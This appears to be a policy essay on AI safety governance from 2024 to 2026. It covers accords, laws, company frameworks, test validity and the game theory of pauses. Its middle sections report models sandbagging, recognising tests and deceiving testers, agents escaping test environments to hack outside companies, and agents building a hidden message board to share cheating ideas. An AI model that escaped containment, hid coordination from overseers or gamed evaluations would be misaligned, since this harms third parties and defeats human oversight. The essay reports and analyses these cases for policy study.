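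### An industry body and a White House accord

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. The three had not decided what powers it would have, and companies outside the group were suspicious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez objected to who would write the guardrails rather than to guardrails in general.

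Two weeks later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name the administration now prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as in use. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
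2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

Supervision by a board and an outsider goes beyond what some companies had promised. But the four layers include no capability threshold, no duty to publish and no condition for halting. Reports go to the company's own board, and the government has no formal role. None of the layers concerns the pace of AI development, although Amodei had called for slowing it just over two weeks before the signing, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis.

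Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that it made self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of AI safety failures. The accord does say that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The third layer depends on who does the auditing, which the accord does not define. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection seems sound. Illinois legislators dealt with the same problem by writing auditors' qualifications into their law.

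The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

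### Who decides under each text

| Text | Who sets the danger threshold | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company, with outside advice | The company, with outsiders as appropriate | The public; governments may see more | The company | No legal penalty |
| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | No common threshold | The company describes its own tests | The public | The company | No legal penalty |
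| EU code and AI Act, 2025 | The company, subject to the Commission's review | The company and, in most cases, independent evaluators | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | The company; the Commission can demand withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53, in force | The company | The company | The public; a state office sees some risks and incidents | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
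| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | The company | The public; a state office sees incidents | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | The company | The company; an outsider audits compliance | The public; the state receives incident reports | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The director of the National Security Agency, for cyberattacks only | The government, if the developer volunteers | The government, which may tell the developer | The company, under the order itself | None under the order |
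| Planned industry body, as Hassabis proposed it | The body | The body | Not settled | Eventually the body, for the US market | Exclusion from the US market |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No common threshold | The company; an outsider audits its controls | The company's board committee | The company | No legal penalty |

The states use thresholds for computation and revenue to determine which developers a law covers, but under all three laws the developer still judges when a model is too dangerous to release.

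### Which practices became binding

Legislators have found it easiest to require companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. California now requires both, and New York and Illinois will too. The European law requires incident reports, and its code requires a framework. According to Khan, one practical reason disclosure succeeded is that companies had already published frameworks and reports that a legislature could copy. Requiring disclosure also lets legislators avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable.

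Independent checks have spread more slowly and in several forms. An evaluator under the European code may test the model, while an auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer complied with the law. Khan pointed out that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint would test whether a laboratory followed its own framework, not whether its public reports were complete. A company with a weak framework could pass such an audit.

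The duty to stop has rarely passed into law or international agreements. Sixteen companies accepted a version of it in Seoul, and the European code includes it, backed by the Commission's powers. But California's governor vetoed a bill that contained one, New York removed its own, and the White House accord has none. The American companies that signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord therefore promised less on this point in 2026 than they had in 2024.

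None of these texts has moved from national law to binding international law. The Seoul commitments were international before California, New York or Illinois had passed a law, and they remain voluntary. That order is closer to the reverse of the path Lehane described, from the states to Congress and then to the world. The EU's rules bind companies across 27 countries and reach any foreign developer that sells there, but the EU already had a legislature and a court that its members had long ago agreed to obey. The United States and China share no comparable institution.

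People who expect voluntary steps to become binding can fairly cite California, which made frameworks compulsory only sixteen months after companies made their promises in Seoul. That roughly fits the timetable Karnofsky sketched in 2024. Europe is a weaker example because the EU had agreed on its law before the Seoul promises, so the legal duty did not grow out of a voluntary one. Company practice did, however, supply much of the detail of the European rules.

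The record also offers some evidence on whether voluntary schemes displace strict laws, but it does not settle the question. California's law comes close to accepting a company's published framework as compliance, as Campos feared. Illinois then added an audit requirement, as Christiano's more hopeful view would predict. Two and a half years is also a short time in which to expect a duty to stop. Members of Congress have already introduced bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act, that the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts to address the problem.

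## Whether company tests and safeguards track the dangers that matter

Nearly all the laws and agreements from 2024 to 2026 let companies choose and run their own tests. An international body that adopted those tests would also adopt their errors and apply them to every developer at once. Social scientists ask whether a measurement is valid (it captures what people want to know) and reliable (different people who use it get consistent results). Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, asked both questions about Anthropic's first framework. Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the company inferred it from observable evidence such as test scores and red-teaming results.

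### Low scores from weak tests

A claim about what an AI model can do means little without an account of the prompts and tools that the testers gave it. A model that fails to repair a faulty program in a single reply may well succeed if it can run the program, read the error message and try again. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, observed that models that fail without tools or careful prompting often succeed with them, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI.

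*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Outsiders with better software, more computing power or different hunches about the model may get more out of it. To apply a capability threshold, a company needs an upper bound, because it has to know that the model cannot yet do the dangerous thing. Google's alert thresholds leave some margin, but nobody can tell whether it is wide enough without knowing how much the tests missed.

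*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, and that results in one format do not predict the size of the difference. A company could therefore report the better result without saying anything false.

The results of small tests also depend a good deal on chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in Google's newer cybersecurity set. A model with an independent 20% chance of solving each challenge would still fail all 13 about one time in 18.

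### Ability and the chance of a catastrophe

Even a perfect measurement of ability would not give the probability of a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial shows a model raising a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 5%. The expected number of extra successes in a year is then

*n* × *b* × (0.05 − 0.01),

where *n* is the number of people who try and *b* is the share of them who get past the model's safeguards. If *b* is 10%, one attempt a year adds 0.004 successes, or one every 250 years. A hundred attempts a year add 0.4, or one every two and a half years. The trial measures only the part in brackets, and the company's test report would look the same in both cases.

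Red-teaming gives some idea of *b*, but attackers may find approaches that the red team did not try. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which simply rephrasing a harmful request got round a model's safety training. It also notes that safeguards sometimes fail in languages rare in the training data. An international body would have to account for this, since red-teamers who work only in English could approve a safeguard that is much weaker in other languages.

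Judging the risk of people losing control of AI requires knowing how often a model would attempt something harmful, but Hubinger said in 2023 that testers did not yet know how to measure this. Even a model that tries may not succeed reliably, and its circumstances may prevent the harm, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A safeguard can also weaken without any change in the model, for example when someone gives the model permissions that the safeguard's testers never considered.

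### Models that recognise a test

A model's tendencies are particularly hard to measure if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In some experiments, models also did worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites further studies of the effect, but leaves open how reliably future systems could recognise a well-designed test.

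Models that recognise a test could weaken a safety rule based on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, a test that caught 80% of the dangerous models left a 2.2% chance that a model which passed was dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well during it, the test would catch only 40 of the 100, and the chance would rise to about 6%. Repeating the test would not help, because the same models would recognise it again.

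Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities if the model cheats, getting the answer by breaking the rules of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checks its cybersecurity tests for cheating and is not aware of any that it missed in its reported results, though missed cases are hard to rule out.

### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic's first framework sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Kasirzadeh found six problems with it, most of which also applied to other companies' frameworks. Companies and legislators have dealt with some of them since:

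| Problem in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The definition of a catastrophe overlooks several models acting together | Thresholds still mostly describe what one model can do |
| It counts only harm that a model causes directly | Google and the European code have added harmful manipulation, which can do damage less directly |
| The highest safety levels have no definition | Google has defined a level for automated AI research, while Anthropic recommends "a strong argument" for safety |
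| The company gives no reason for drawing the line at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI used similar figures in 2025 |
| Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every attack | Trials with novices and tests by outside groups supplement it |
| Nobody holds a developer responsible for putting a model in too low a class | California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and the European Commission can demand a model's withdrawal |

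Accountability has improved most, and the link between test scores and the amount of risk has improved much less. An international body would depend on that link to decide whether to stop a model. Kasirzadeh suggested that, until better methods existed, companies should set much more conservative thresholds for higher levels and release models in stages, showing at each stage that it was safe to continue. Companies have adopted staged release, as with Gemini 4 Argon, but they still decide for themselves when to move to the next stage.

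### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues measured how far the frameworks fall short of practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, and included Siméon Campos, who had criticised responsible scaling policies in 2023. They scored twelve companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere, against 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them.

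Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
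| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A regulator could greatly improve governance by requiring every company to do what the best one already promises. The same approach would improve analysis and evaluation, the area an international body would most want to borrow from, much less. Even the companies' best practices combined score only 39% there, so the missing practices would still have to be developed.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and frameworks tended to describe open research questions instead of protections. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

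These scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warned that a company may do more or less than that. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and accepted that scoring involves judgement. The criteria also come from a risk management scheme that Campos helped to design, so a company that preferred another approach would lose marks. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot hold companies to much, but weak evidence about whether a particular test works. Anthropic and Google have also revised their frameworks since, so the ranking may have changed.

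### Two international assessments

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how it behaves in use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

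In July 2026 a panel of forty scientists and other experts, which the UN General Assembly had set up, published its first findings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists six problems of measurement:

- Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share.
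- Models may have memorised the answers to published tests.
- Many tests have become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one. On one test of graduate-level science, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.
- Models can deceive their testers.
- Models may know when they are in a test.
- Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, are harder to assess, and several agents together can create risks that tests of a single agent will miss.

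The panel also describes three responses. Testers can give models tasks in working computer environments instead of quizzes, but these environments are expensive and few organisations have paid for them. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders would need much deeper access to commercial models to do this. Developers can track what models do after release, but they have no common standard for doing so without exposing users' private data. This monitoring may also come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

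Both assessments support the case against copying company tests unchanged, but they are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel. Tech Policy Press also criticised the panel for relying heavily on evidence from developers when it described what AI can do. That objection weakens the panel's findings on measurement less, since developers have little reason to exaggerate how weak their tests are. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, which is a more serious limit for a body concerned with existential risk. The panel also found that how much AI actually helps people make biological weapons remains poorly understood.

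### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of their hacking ability had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that the announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and that it found three cases in which a model had got into an outside organisation's systems. Early in August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. OpenAI's agent had found its own way out of the test environment, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the Anthropic and Meta incidents to setup errors that left the internet accessible.

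An outside firm called Irregular ran Anthropic's tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Older models carried on even after finding evidence that the systems were real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and said that in most cases the models were wrong about whether the environment was real. This suggests that a model's behavior can depend heavily on whether it thinks it is in a test.

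Critics take the incidents as proof that the companies could not contain their own tests. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said so in Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), and added that a warning about a model's remarkable hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Other evidence supports this reading. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that in the spring, models in other OpenAI tests set up a hidden message board to exchange ideas for cheating, and that staff did not notice for weeks. None of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had detected the intrusion, and Anthropic found out only when it looked back.

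Andrew Soltan of Oxford University told Xinhua that the testers had deliberately switched off the models' guardrails, so the episode showed why safeguards matter and was not a case of AI "going rogue on its own". His explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a rule requiring tests and safeguards only before public release would not have covered it.

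Supporters of company testing can reply that the incidents came to light because companies tested dangerous abilities before release and then told the public. One disclosure led a competitor to search its own records. Outsiders could also examine the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the break-in over several days. Kasirzadeh had said in 2024 that the frameworks overlooked this danger of models acting together.

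But disclosure depended on each company's judgement. Google knew in July of three similar cases involving its own model but did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to a September account by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time once it determined it was in a real company's systems. Google's view of the harm may be defensible, but other developers could have learned from the cases two months earlier.

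Moving the tests to a public body would not remove the problem either. Between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also exceeded their permitted limits. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, mostly from one sustained line of activity by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It had chosen permissive test conditions, including access to the open internet, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

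The incidents are therefore strong evidence against copying the containment methods the companies used in July. They support reviewing old test runs and publishing the findings, because both produced new knowledge. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for federal standards on testing and containment, and for a duty to disclose, which would mean the company could no longer choose whether to publish.

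Stricter containment makes tests less realistic. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that some models may need controlled access to the real internet, because a test should resemble the threat it measures. *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*, an article by Yang on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Irregular is working with others in the industry on new testing standards. A sealed and artificial environment protects outsiders, but a model may recognise it more easily and do less in it than it could elsewhere. An international body would probably have to accept less realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, since an escape could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

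### What a shared international test would need

A shared test would first need tasks that developers have never seen and models cannot have learned. The United Nations panel notes that testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. Secrecy is harder to arrange between countries. If an American institute held all the tasks, a Chinese developer could not tell whether they were fair. If both governments held them, either could pass them to its own companies. A developer's staff could also record any task that testers send to a model on the developer's computers. The testing body would therefore have to obtain the model's weights and run it on its own machines, or replace tasks after each use. Both are expensive, and many developers and governments would resist handing over the weights.

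Developers and institutes would also need common levels of severity. Anthropic found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, while the British institute found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly four thousand times the first, but the comparison is almost useless for judging which tests were safer, because Anthropic's count covers intrusions into real organisations and the institute's includes lesser breaches of the rules under permissive conditions. Google's cases would rank low on a scale based on damage and much higher on one based on whether a model entered somebody else's system. A usable scale would record both, along with whether the model continued after learning that the system was real and how long people took to notice. Levels for dangerous abilities also need common definitions, so that "severe" means the same thing in every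 laboratory.

Finally, a second laboratory should repeat the test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that the first laboratory publish its prompts, tools and computing budget, and a repeat is possible only if it does. Repeating the test would catch mistakes in the set-up and results that depended on luck. It would probably miss rare behaviour. If a model breaks out in one run in 47,000, a laboratory that does 1,000 runs has only about a 2% chance of seeing it. An exact repeat would also share any flaw in the test's design, including signs that let a model recognise the test. The second laboratory should therefore run the original test first, and then try to draw out the same ability with a test of its own.

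## Whether companies keep their own rules when keeping them is costly

A safety test does little if the company ignores a bad result. Acting on one may mean holding back a model while a rival sells a similar one, so a company's willingness to follow its own rules depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two developers, one choice

In a hypothetical case, two developers have equally capable models, and each developer can hold back or proceed. The table shows one developer's payoffs on an invented scale that counts both profit and safety. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

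| | The rival holds back | The rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| This developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This developer proceeds | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Two developers are each better off if both hold back than if both proceed, but one that holds back alone gets nothing. The outcome depends on the payoff from proceeding while the other holds back.

If that payoff is 3, a developer that is sure its rival will hold back will do the same, because 4 beats 3. It proceeds only if it fears that the rival will proceed. If it assigns probability *p* to the rival holding back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it holds back when *p* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which trustworthy information that the rival will hold back is enough to sustain restraint.

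If the payoff for proceeding alone is 5, a company does better by proceeding whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or proceeds (2 instead of 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty helps, even with perfect information about the rival. A penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice if the rival also holds back, but each company must still trust the other to do so. A penalty above 2 makes holding back better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, both thresholds double.

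If the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, a rival's threat to resume can serve as the penalty. With these numbers, the threat works if each developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. It fails if proceeding alone for one round gives a developer a lead that the other can never make up, which is one of the fears about AI systems that build their own successors.

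People who see company practice as the first step towards international rules mostly write as if the payoff were 3. OpenAI's September standards would let countries compare evidence but would not impose licences or penalties. This approach makes sense if developers would hold back once they could see others doing so. Karnofsky is a partial exception, since he expected large commercial opportunities to eventually outweigh voluntary promises. He seems to assume a payoff of 3 in the early stage, when holding back sacrifices little, and 5 later.

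Those who want public bodies to make the decisions rely on assumption 5, and therefore want an agency that can block a release or a treaty that obliges states to enforce a pause. Most critics who reject company practice apply the same assumption to governments as well as companies, which is why MIRI's draft treaty allows sanctions and even military strikes. These critics think that proceeding would be a disaster for everyone, including the developer that did it. But developers act on the payoff they expect, and one overconfident developer could be enough to cause it. Plan A uses both remedies, with audits to provide the information and data centres within a rival's reach to provide the penalty.

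Companies' records on earlier promises are better evidence of which figure is right than their public statements, which are consistent with both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Their point concerns the 0 in the table, which is the same in both cases. A company that offers to slow down if others do may mean it, or it may hope to proceed alone once they have stopped.

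### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to red-team their models, protect model weights and report what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

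The research team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point on an indicator only if the public evidence was sufficient.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's businesses better.

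Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, but all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing what a product can do also helps to sell it.

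We would expect this pattern if companies kept the easy promises and neglected the hard ones, but the study cannot prove that they did. A company may protect its weights very well and say little about how, because the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future commitments include a way to verify them. The study also cannot show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing a model, so the scores provide little evidence of how companies behave when keeping a promise requires the greatest sacrifice.

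### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in the same month, committing 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was meant to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported at the time, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never delivered the share of computing power it had promised.

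The wording of the promise made it hard to check from outside. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule, so at any point before 2027 it could have said that the computing power was still to come. The amount was also set at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total had doubled three times over the four years, the promised amount would have been only 2.5% of it. An international agreement that reserved resources for safety would have to state the share, the date and who could inspect the accounts.

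### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable. Critics and defenders argued about these commitments in 2023.

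Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. The new text separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. Anthropic said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member who objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

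A promise to pause is meant to bind a company that may later want to change its mind. A company that drops the promise when competition gets harder does so in the very situation the promise was for. Anthropic answers that competition also changes what a pause would achieve. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated this with invented but plausible numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when your own company develops AI quickly and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but it relies on a company's opinion of its own carefulness, which is the weakness Campos saw in the "white knight clause".

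In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's old policy with somewhat stronger safeguards at the company, with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with the state laws that followed. But he also thinks that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that with version 3 it has basically given up on hard commitments.

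None of this was a breach. Anthropic amended its policy in public and still lists the earlier versions on its website, so anyone can see what it withdrew. Other companies have been less open. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing development. A company that follows such a rule may not have given anything up, and a company can avoid breaking its rules by rewriting them.

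### The pauses of 2026

Companies nevertheless did stop some of their work in 2026:

| When | Company | What it stopped | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, announced in August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and the risks of more capable models |
| By early September | Anthropic | Some training | Incidents with agents across the industry |
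| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's escape from a training environment |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next generation | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment |

OpenAI's first pause was narrow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company's largest planned training run also stayed on hold, but smaller runs continued so that staff could test the new protections. The new safety monitoring may turn out to be more expensive than the two-week pause, because its 20% cost in computing power continues after the pause ends.

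Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic said the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Less than three weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had paused some training. Either Anthropic had learned something in between, or its original judgement was less firm than it looked.

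OpenAI disclosed its September pause only on 30 November, and said it had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks bypassed the limits on its internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's reporting.

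OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, which may have been smaller than it sounds because a pause in training can free chips for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in the same month the company was so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Anthropic's delay is the more interesting case because no accident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei announced that pretraining would start at least six weeks late. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026)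 reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). New shareholders might dislike a delay, which would make it more costly, but a company that has just raised that much can also easily afford one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already pointed out in September that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning. A general slowdown would suit a leading company that wanted to stay ahead, even if its concern was genuine. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*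 (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

The pauses suggest that the 0 in the table is too low for a stop of a few weeks. Two companies held back without a binding agreement and remained among the leaders. But according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting in February that no company could slow down without help from regulators, and nothing since has tested whether a company could do so for a year. The pauses are also poor evidence that written rules work. Anthropic's came after it had withdrawn its promise to pause. OpenAI's August measures over Astra are the closest example of a company following its framework, but OpenAI was rewriting that framework at the time.

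### OpenAI's shared limits

Along with its account of the September pause, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were strong enough before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

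OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* successive pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a developer can calculate it during training, before anyone has built a test for a particular danger.

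Perplexity is much less suitable as a treaty limit. A model's score depends on the text used to test it, and OpenAI measured its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed the measure, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some of the gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers. A developer could therefore keep its model's perplexity above an agreed minimum and still build a more dangerous system. Perplexity also does not measure whether a model would act against people.

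The proposal names no first limit, no checker and no penalty. Without a checker, it would not sustain restraint even if the payoff for proceeding alone were only 3, because no developer could be confident that its rivals were holding back. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), was more specific about what should trigger a joint pause. If evaluations found dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, the others would also pause related research and development. They would all resume only after somebody had analysed the danger, put precautions in place and shown that the models met certain safety thresholds. Under that scheme, OpenAI's competitors would also have paused in September, provided that OpenAI had told them about its own pause then instead of in November.

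### Evaluators inside the companies

Any agreement of this kind needs someone who can verify that a developer has stopped. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone would know whether Anthropic's delay was genuine, since the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The reply was that a whistleblower would probably come forward, which is possible but a weak basis for a treaty.

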